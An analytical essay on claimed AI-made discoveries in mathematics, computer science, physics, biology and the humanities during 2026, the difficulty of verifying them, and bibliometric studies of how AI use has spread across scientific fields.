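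In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of the proof checker Lean, told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. Seven weeks later OpenAI published such a proof, 166 pages long. Lean, which is designed to catch such filler, accepted it. Human readers were much slower, and in September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof.

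### How many problems OpenAI solved in October

On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics, which The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* attributes to the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* also counts 722 manuscripts, while Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* mentions 372 problems and "over 700 pages".

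The two counts almost certainly measure different things, with 722 documents covering 372 problems, or about two per problem. Engadget's page count looks like a mistake, since it would mean the 722 manuscripts average about one page each. Engadget describes the contents as "solutions and progress", so OpenAI did not solve all 372 problems. OpenAI has warned that the results it hadn't translated into Lean could contain errors.

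### One announcement, two fields or three

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, and journalists sorted them into fields in different ways.

The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether any assignment of values to a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, or about 1.27 × 10^30 when n is 100. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the worst cases still take at least c^n steps for some constant c greater than 1. A subexponential method would eventually take fewer than c^n steps for every such c. For example, raising n from 100 to 400 multiplies 2^√n, which is subexponential, by about a thousand, but 1.1^n by more than a trillion.

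OpenAI says its model found a subexponential method that can also count the solutions, which is more than a disproof of the hypothesis requires. Anthropic published its own disproof hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), both companies date their discovery to 16 October, and Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm without human input. If so, any model of that strength could probably have solved the problem by then. But rumours can also lead companies to try the same problems at the same time, as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes showed.

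Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, so the proofs need careful checking. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker result about speed than the paper claims, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that copies of the AI that wrote Anthropic's proof also reviewed it. The title is a little unfair, because Lean checks every logical step regardless of who wrote it. But Lean can't check whether the theorem in its files matches the one in the paper, and Anthropic acknowledges that it left this comparison to AI models. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expects OpenAI's proof to hold up but thinks people have to make that comparison themselves.

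Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are organising a human review without pay. They stressed in an open letter that their involvement doesn't certify the result. By 28 November, Novaknown could find no human confirmation, but some people were working through the argument, including the blogger and physics PhD Siggy (2026) in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

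OpenAI's second result is a proof of a 1991 conjecture by Christopher Sogge about how waves become smoother when averaged over time. OpenAI says the proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a 1917 puzzle about the smallest area in which a needle can turn round. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had solved the three-dimensional case in 2025, and Wang won a Fields Medal this year partly for that work.

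The third result is a proof that certain quantum field theories exist in the strict mathematical sense, including the theory of the strong force that binds quarks. Physicists have used these theories for decades without such a proof. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* notes that OpenAI's work includes a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another Millennium problem. The full problem also requires proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. The group examining the work, led by Nobel laureate David Gross, decided to write its own account before releasing the AI's material.

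SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* and Webtekno classify the wave result as mathematics and the field theories as physics. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) calls both mathematical, and some coverage classifies the wave result as physics. The same announcement can therefore count as progress in two fields or three. Infobae's grouping is the most useful for judging how broad the model's abilities are, because all three results are theorems and none needed a new measurement.

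### More computer science in November

On 6 November the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the problems on which quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. David Turturean built the research system, gave it the problem and checked the output, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on its third day.

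On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly, and Valiant conjectured that no comparably fast method exists for permanents. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic proves that the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent of an n-by-n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant, while OpenAI's exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any polynomial n^k, which equals exp(k log n), so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

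In August OpenAI had only a bound of about n^4/log n for a more restricted type of calculation, one of the ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The models therefore seem to have improved a lot in under four months. Three separately written programs have accepted Anthropic's November proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

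A day later OpenAI claimed to have found the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, a calculation central to modern AI. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 steps by the school method, and Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about n^2.81 are enough. OpenAI's October release included a method with exponent 9/4, and the November paper proves that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was even more surprised by the proof of a lower limit than by its value. He had expected that proving any lower limit above 2 would be almost as hard as solving the P versus NP problem, which remains open. He also mentions a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge and Anthropic produced shortly before.

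Root.cz reports that many of these results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are multidimensional tables of numbers. One idea may therefore account for several of the discoveries.

### Physics without a proof checker

Early in 2026, OpenAI announced a preprint on gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Its title states that a class of quantities used to calculate the probabilities of certain interactions is not zero. Its authors include four physicists, among them Andrew Strominger of Harvard, so specialists took responsibility for the result from the start.

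An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology, according to Sky News Arabia. Because the problems were unpublished, the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. In some cases it disagreed with the experts' solutions, and the researchers found small errors in their own working when they rechecked it. The test shows that the model calculates well, but the results aren't discoveries, because experts had chosen the questions and already had solutions. Suvrat Raju, a physicist, thinks current models still lack the taste to pick a question worth asking.

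Taste in choosing research problems is harder to test, but one researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper on it together. The models produced a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity has had a worse reception than the gluon paper. He used about 400 million input and output tokens with GPT-6 Astra, according to IO+, and OpenAI supplied the computing power. The theory reproduces the standard formula for black hole entropy, including a known correction, and Einstein's equations at low energies. Any theory of quantum gravity has to do this, but it is weak evidence that this one is right, because a physicist using a model can keep adjusting an argument until it produces the known formula. Jonathan Oppenheim's complaint that the AI introduced problems is therefore more serious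 than Peter Woit's remark about publicity. Lean could in principle check the mathematics, but only an observation could show that the theory describes gravity.

### Chemistry and materials

The best-known AI result in materials science came from a specialised system. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (2023) describes GNoME, a DeepMind neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable. GNoME proposed 2.2 million structures, and calculations suggested that 381,000 of them were stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of these independently.

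The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The team at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none was new. Predicting a stable crystal now takes little effort, but chemists still have to find ones that people can make and use.

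### Biology and medicine

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had used Claude to discover an enzyme system that might succeed the gene-editing technique CRISPR. According to The Economist, he said AI-powered biology was on an "exponential trend". The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

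If the group is right, the enzymes may still be as valuable as Anthropic hopes, but they are much weaker evidence that a general model can make discoveries in biology. Outsiders can't easily determine how much the group contributed, because the evidence is in private conversations with a commercial product. OpenAI has a similar but milder problem with Navier–Stokes. It says nobody on the project saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped train its models.

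A similar question arose about DeepMind's co-scientist before its general release. Google's *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) describes an early version, in which copies of Gemini ranked their hypotheses in a tournament and improved the winners. Some of the leukaemia drugs it suggested slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. José Penadés of Imperial College London also asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its leading suggestion was that they use the tails of different viruses. His team had already found this but had not published it. New Scientist later reported that the system had been given an earlier paper by the same team that contained an important clue. Picking the right idea from the literature is still useful, and Swanson's discovery about fish oil was much the same kind of work.

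OpenAI's largest biological project used a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. According to Noahpinion, thousands of agents examined data on how disrupting genes affects different cells in the mouse brain, searched the literature and proposed explanations. OpenAI's team estimates that comparable work would take people months to a year. The agents reproduced earlier findings, and experts who hadn't seen the agents' ratings agreed with them about which leads were new and valuable. The results include ideas about brain disease, but no treatments yet. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, expects a golden age of science but calls the biological results so far minor and preliminary.

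### The humanities

Yale's Beinecke Library holds an unsigned sketchbook from 1808 that depicts a journey from Montreal to Fort William. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who drew it. The model named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, and found a travel journal of his that a 2014 doctoral dissertation cites. Humphries compared the sketchbook with the journal, and the handwriting and descriptions of the journey matched. Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man but didn't find the journal.

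The other main example came from specialised models. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 burned the scrolls of a library at Herculaneum, some so badly that nobody could unroll them. Competitors for a prize trained models to detect ink in X-ray scans of the scrolls, and in early 2024 the winning team revealed more than 2,000 Greek characters. Papyrologists could read them, but no chatbot could have found them by reasoning about text. As with proteins and the weather, the evidence wasn't in words, and the specialised system was ahead.

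### Whether one model worked in several fields

OpenAI's unreleased model is the best candidate for a single system that has advanced several fields. Infobae attributes all three results of 26 October to one system. If the same model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, it produced major results in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics within seven weeks. But these results were all proofs, and moving from fluid equations to logic problems is a much smaller step than moving to cell biology.

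Families of models have worked in more fields than single models have. Versions of Claude have contributed to mathematics, computer science and biology since July, and Fable 5.2 identified the artist of the sketchbook. GPT-6 Astra and closely related models have worked on mathematics, quantum gravity and the sketchbook. This is good evidence for the one-model claim but weaker evidence for many fields advancing at once, because the results outside mathematics and computer science are small, disputed or unfinished.

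The results also vary widely in importance. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would affect hundreds of papers, while naming the artist of one sketchbook affects a handful of scholars. Even within mathematics, a problem's reputation can be misleading. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard, so some famous problems could have easy solutions. A better sign of importance is whether other researchers build on a result. For example, outside mathematicians checked OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and wrote a companion paper. By August, OpenAI could list five further papers by other researchers that followed from the disproof.

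### Whether automatic checking explains the pattern

AI discoveries are concentrated in fields where a computer can check the answer. The Economist suggests that developers like these fields partly because they suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In computer security, Claude Mythos devised an attack in July on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Researchers can test this kind of attack by running it.

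But mathematics has other advantages that could produce the same pattern. It needs no laboratory, almost all of it is in writing, and mathematicians publish lists of open problems. Theoretical physics shares most of these advantages but usually works without formal proofs. It has had fewer major AI results, and the most ambitious one without a formal proof, on quantum gravity, is disputed. This favours the checking explanation, though there are few cases.

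Materials science also partly fits this pattern. Computers can estimate whether a crystal is stable, and AI has made hundreds of thousands of such predictions. They turned out to be less valuable than one might expect from their number, because stability is only part of what chemists want. In mathematics, by contrast, a correct proof of the right statement is nearly all that mathematicians want, although they also want to understand it.

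The sketchbook and the unit-distance problem are exceptions, since people did the checking. But in both cases a few specialists could do it without a long experiment, so how quickly a result can be checked may matter more than whether the checking is automated.

Automatic checking could help during training, during the search for an answer, or afterwards, when a company needs to persuade people. OpenAI's descriptions suggest that it didn't help in the search for the company's biggest results. Its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean, and the Lean check of the 3-SAT result came a day after the discovery. In DeepMind's work on Erdős's problems, by contrast, Lean was part of the system that found the proofs. For OpenAI's models, automatic checking probably mattered most in training and in making the claims believable, though the agents could also run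 code to test ideas as they worked.

If checkable problems taught the models to reason in ways that also work elsewhere, discoveries in other fields may just come later. If the models learned mainly how to prove things, discoveries could stay concentrated in mathematics and computer science. In the training experiments, training on mathematics helped with scientific calculation but barely helped with medical knowledge, which suggests something in between.

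### What the announcements leave out

Companies choose which results to announce, and they seldom say how often they failed. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems in September and reported solving one. The work used about 300 billion output tokens, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The other problems didn't get a full trial because staff moved agents off them, but OpenAI did disclose the attempts.

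OpenAI disclosed less in August. It put the cost of finding its ten results at roughly $2,000, apparently in total, although the programmer Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each. He also noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without success. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model solved ten problems out of 12 or ten out of 1,000. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) is more informative because outside mathematicians had set ten problems and the company published its attempts at all of them.

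Independent tests can expose failures that announcements omit. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana, wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a leading AI conference. But in an evaluation cited by IO+, 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors.

Some claimed discoveries turn out not to be new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected them. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Later claims have had much better support, but a Lean check wouldn't catch this mistake, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid.

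AGMAI, an independent panel on AI in mathematics based at the Institute for Advanced Study, has urged companies to disclose how they select problems and to put results in archives they don't control. It also advised against choosing in advance which mathematicians see a result first, since this makes access unequal and lets a company benefit from the reputations of those it chooses. OpenAI did this the next day with its computer science and physics results.

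Selective publication may also distort the comparison between fields. Companies have good reason to publish a theorem, since it brings publicity and has little direct commercial value. But a promising drug molecule could be very valuable, which gives a company reason to keep it secret until it has a patent. Chemistry and biology may therefore have more AI discoveries than the public record shows.

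Checking has also fallen behind in the fields where AI is strongest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen responded to an August result that extended his 2016 theorem. He presumed the proof was correct because of the Lean version, but said he would need time to digest it. Impagliazzo told AFP, in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He now expects AI to do much or most of the solving and people to do the rest, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

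## What publication records show about AI use across the sciences

Databases of published papers cover far more of science than the discoveries that companies announce. Several teams have searched these databases for signs of AI and found some in every field they examined. In this research, "AI" can mean specialised machine learning, such as a neural network that a geologist trains to pick out earthquakes, or a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, which a geologist might use to improve a draft. The first is relevant to the one-method claim and the second to the one-model claim. The use of general-purpose models shows up in publication records mostly through its effect on writing.

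### How researchers detect AI use

Authors who use AI as a research method usually say so in the title or abstract, so researchers can find these papers by searching for terms such as "neural network" or by training a classifier to recognise them. Authors who get AI help with writing often don't mention it, so researchers look for words that language models overuse. For example, if a word appears in 1% of abstracts that people write alone, 21% of those that a model has edited, and 3% of all abstracts this year, the edited share α satisfies 0.03 = 0.01(1 − α) + 0.21α, so α is 10%. Real studies combine many words to make this estimate.

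In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied how vocabulary changed in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and 40% in some groups. These are minimum figures because a model may edit an abstract without adding any telltale words, and authors can remove the ones it adds.

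The words that suggest a paper was written with a language model also change over time. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that "delve" was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Anyone who kept counting "delve" would wrongly conclude that fewer scientists were using language models. Counting such words can also overestimate use, because scientists may pick them up from what they read.

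Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the method. For civil and environmental engineering abstracts from 2025, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives 26.9% by one method and 18.8% by another. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) puts the figure for papers published in December 2025 far above Kobak and colleagues' minimum for 2024. Use surely grew in between, but such a large jump probably also reflects a more sensitive test.

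None of these methods can show what the model contributed. A model that corrected the grammar and one that suggested the hypothesis could leave the same traces, while a model that found a proof might leave none if a person wrote the paper.

### AI as a research method in 41 million papers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Nature, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves, so the results don't cover the two fields with the most important AI discoveries of 2026.

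The team trained a classifier on papers from AI journals and conferences, and it classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. On 1,320 papers labelled by experts, its F1 score, which reflects both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.875 out of a maximum of 1. This may overstate its accuracy on the full collection. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that used AI, so the score either depends on very few cases or comes from a sample with unusually many. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when AI papers are so rare. If 75 papers in 10,000 use AI and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it produces about 50 false alarms.

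Most of the AI in this study is specialised machine learning. Common methods include neural networks for analysing images and even principal component analysis, a statistical technique also used to look for a general factor in test scores. Language models appear among the common methods only in recent years. Hao and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found similar results, but those papers could use any kind of AI, so the results aren't specific to language models.

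AI use grew in all six disciplines. The share of papers using it rose about 11-fold in geology, the smallest increase, and 52-fold in biology, the largest. The share of researchers using it rose 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics. These multiples are large partly because hardly anyone used AI in 1980.

Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations in every discipline. Overall, they published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations. (The paper has "times more", but the team almost certainly meant "times as many", the wording in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.) Junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for the rest. The evidence that they were more likely to become leaders at all is weaker, because the difference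 was statistically significant in only four of the six disciplines, even by a lenient test.

### Why scientists who use AI publish more

Much of the gap in output probably reflects who gets counted as an AI user. The study classifies scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose every paper had the same 1% chance of using AI. About 26% of scientists with 30 papers would then count as AI users, compared with 3% of those with three papers. AI users would look far more productive even if AI had no effect on their output.

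Hao and colleagues also compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. The raw differences were about 200% and 380%. The matched comparison is a much better guide to what AI does for a career, though early users may also have been more ambitious or worked in richer laboratories. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

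### How AI can spread while its topics stay narrow

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using a language model that represents each paper as a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 papers that used AI at random, found their average position and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

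The paper's summary says that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by this amount, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The team compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science before and after AI. Fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, so the rest could be as varied as ever. Papers that share almost any method would also cover a somewhat narrower range of topics. Those that use electron microscopes, for example, can only be about things the microscopes can show.

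AI use can spread to every topic in a discipline and still be concentrated in a few. Suppose a discipline has ten topics, with 100 papers a year on each. Researchers use AI in 30% of the papers on two topics with plenty of data, and in 1% of the papers on the other eight. Every topic now has AI papers, but 60 of the 68 are on those two topics. The discipline as a whole still studies what it did before. It would become narrower only if researchers left the other eight topics to work on those two.

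Hao and colleagues found that researchers tend to use AI more in topics with more data. The correlation between a topic's share of AI papers and how often its papers mention data was 0.24 before 2015, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, and 0.43 since then. A topic's earlier citations and funding had almost no correlation with AI use. But AI papers covered a narrower range even when the team compared topics with similar amounts of data, so data can't be the whole explanation.

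The team also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that many researchers are working on the same popular problems without engaging with each other. But scientists in unrelated areas may be borrowing the same AI method and have no reason to read each other. The study's data give this explanation some support, because the papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite a non-AI paper.

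Bekkerman and colleagues looked for narrowing in whole disciplines by measuring how much vocabulary two randomly chosen papers shared, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics barely changed. Computer science became steadily less varied, but the trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, largely because more papers included standard statements about licensing, data and contributors. Most of the change disappeared when the team removed 105 of these stock phrases. The measure may miss modest narrowing because two random papers share so little vocabulary to begin with, but these results show no sign that language models have made whole disciplines much narrower.

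It is also unclear how much harm a narrower range of topics would do. Across 252 subfields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between a subfield's range of topics and either its citations or a measure of its novelty. They conclude that variety does a subfield no harm, but the result is no evidence that variety helps.

### The spread of AI before ChatGPT

In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, Dolan and colleagues traced the earlier history of AI in about 77 million papers from 1985 to 2022, across 20 fields including the humanities. They counted a paper as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one term from an expert-checked list. Nearly 9% of papers from 2022 met this test. That is far above Hao and colleagues' 0.75%, but Duede and colleagues included computer science and engineering, counted papers that only discussed AI, and reported a single recent year rather than a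 45-year average.

AI papers spread to a wider range of journals in all 20 fields, but in 16 of those fields they also became less similar to the field's other papers. The table gives percentage changes in similarity since 1985 for some of the fields.

| Field | AI papers compared with AI papers in computer science | AI papers compared with other papers in the same field |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental science | +42.7 | −12.7 |
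| Materials science | +42.9 | −9.6 |
| Mathematics | +10.0 | −7.9 |
| Chemistry | +42.9 | −6.4 |
| Medicine | +37.4 | −6.2 |
| Physics | +28.6 | −5.3 |
| Biology | +27.8 | −2.0 |
| Philosophy | −18.5 | +3.1 |

Duede and colleagues compare AI research to oil in water, because it spreads through a field without mixing well with the rest of it. The comparison is a little strong, since the average similarity within a field was still 0.94 out of 1. The natural sciences seem to have borrowed methods from computer science, while philosophers probably wrote about AI as a subject. This pattern fits the one-method claim well but provides little evidence for or against the one-model claim, because the data end just as ChatGPT appeared and the keyword search can't separate using AI from writing about it.

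### Language-model use by discipline

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the text in 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024 was modified by language models. The table gives their highest estimates, as reported in UNU's *Adoption and Detection Overview*, Briefly's *How scientists caught AI writing their colleagues' papers* and Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?*.

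| Field or source | Estimated share modified by a language model |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18% |
| Biology preprints on bioRxiv | 10.3% |
| Physics | 9.8% |
| Nature Portfolio journals | Up to 9% |
| Mathematics | 7.8% |

UNU describes the computer science figure as a share of abstracts, and Briefly as a share of sentences. Briefly is probably right, because the method estimates how much of a large body of text a model has changed and doesn't identify individual papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, adds that AI use was higher in crowded research areas and among first authors who post preprints often.

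Other studies also find that computer science is ahead. Bekkerman and colleagues found the largest changes in vocabulary in computer science and the smallest in mathematics. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), one detector classified 21% of computer science reviews from 2023 to 2025 and 14% of other computer science papers as containing AI-generated text. The figures from a second detector were 20% and 11%.

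*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that use of "underscore" grew by 3,300% in mathematics between 2022 and 2024, almost as much as the 3,580% in computer science. The word was so rare in 2022 that even a large percentage increase could involve few papers. Growth in similar words was below 500% in some fields, including psychology and the arts and humanities.

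Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied whether scientists publish more once they start using a language model. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and dated each author's first use from the first abstract with signs of a model's writing. Relative to similar authors who showed no such signs, these authors increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, which is mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science; by 52.9% on bioRxiv; and by 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. They left out core AI research, which was growing fast anyway.

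Much of the benefit was probably help with English, which makes gains in such different fields weaker evidence for the one-model claim. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two sites. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but this pattern is hard to explain if the models were mainly contributing scientific ideas. The overall gains may also be overestimated. A model's help can be detected only after an author posts a paper, so the recorded start of use tends to fall in a productive period.

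Kusumegi and colleagues also found that users of language models cited a wider range of work, including more books and slightly newer and less-cited papers. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, since a scientist can read more widely while working on the same popular problem.

*Transforming scholarly landscapes* separates language models from other machine learning by tracking citations from papers outside computer science to 106 influential language models. This avoids guessing from a paper's vocabulary, but it misses people who use a chatbot without citing it. It also counts models with as few as 100 million parameters, which researchers often train for a single task, so a citation doesn't prove that somebody used a general-purpose model.

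### Use is not progress

Mathematics shows that these measures are a poor guide to where AI will advance science. It had the lowest share of AI-modified text in Liang and colleagues' estimates and the smallest change in vocabulary in Bekkerman and colleagues' data, yet general-purpose models have since produced their biggest discoveries in that field.

More papers need not mean more knowledge. Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprints with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference when they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely when they did. Reviewers can no longer rely on fluent, sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work. Citations are also a limited measure of scientific progress. Hao and colleagues report that AI papers receive more citations but score lower on disruption, a measure of whether a paper sends later research in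 a new direction. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that AI's net effect on creativity is uncertain even in theory, because AI may make it easier to search near existing ideas and harder to explore distant ones.

Most of the data also predate the models that made this year's discoveries. Kusumegi and colleagues' preprints stop in June 2024, Liang and colleagues' papers in September 2024, and Hao and colleagues' in March 2025. Even Bekkerman and colleagues' data stop in 2025. Peer review adds a delay, so the effects of 2026's models on most sciences may not appear in journals until 2027 or later.

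## Why equal competence may still give unequal progress

If an AI became as good as the best researchers in every science on the same day, the sciences could still advance at very different speeds, because thinking takes up most of the time in some projects and only a small part in others. A researcher who thinks faster will finish a mathematical proof sooner, but will still have to wait for cells to grow in a biology experiment.

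### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow parts of a calculation limit how much anyone gains by speeding up the rest. The same is true of research. Suppose thinking takes a share f of a project's time and AI makes it s times faster. The thinking then takes f/s of the original time and everything else still takes 1 − f, so the whole project speeds up by

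1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project lasts 100 weeks and 90 of them are spent thinking, an AI that thinks 10 times faster cuts those 90 weeks to 9. The project then takes 19 weeks, which is about 5.3 times faster. If thinking takes only 30 of the 100 weeks, the same AI cuts the project to 73 weeks, which is about 1.4 times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Speed-up if AI thinks 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI thinks instantly |
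|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 100 |

When f is 0.3, even an infinitely fast thinker barely improves on one that is 10 times faster than people.

Amdahl's law treats the other tasks as fixed, but a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this. If machines account for a third of a laboratory's spending and become infinitely good at what they do, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. The laboratory can also move its machine budget to the remaining tasks, which then get 1.5 times as much money. With bottlenecks of the strength Jones considers typical, the two effects multiply to 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machines' work, because the rest needs microscopes or particle accelerators, the combined speed-up falls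 to 1.44.

If f is a share of spending, the limit in Jones's formula rises from 10 to 100 when f is 0.9, but only from about 1.4 to 2 when f is 0.3. Reallocating money therefore widens the gap between fields. The formula also assumes that spending more can speed up the work, which isn't always true, since a second incubator doesn't make the cells in the first one divide faster.

Jones takes the typical strength of bottlenecks from a 2019 study of hundreds of fields. That study looked at differences between people, so it may be a poor guide to machines. But he also has a good argument from experience. His computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has sped up far less than that.

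### Which fields are near each end

Jones expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly. The available estimates of duration are mostly rough, but they fit this ranking.

Mathematical proofs require almost nothing but thinking. OpenAI's agents found and checked their Navier–Stokes proof in less than five days. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that the average result in OpenAI's October collection took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 open problems and sorted the output into 372 families of results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them.

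DeBardeleben's other example is a public table of the largest known networks with a given number of links per point and a given maximum distance between points. In 2026, contributors set 192 records by 7 October, covering 80 of the table's 126 cases. He doesn't claim that AI caused the increase, because the table's older history is incomplete.

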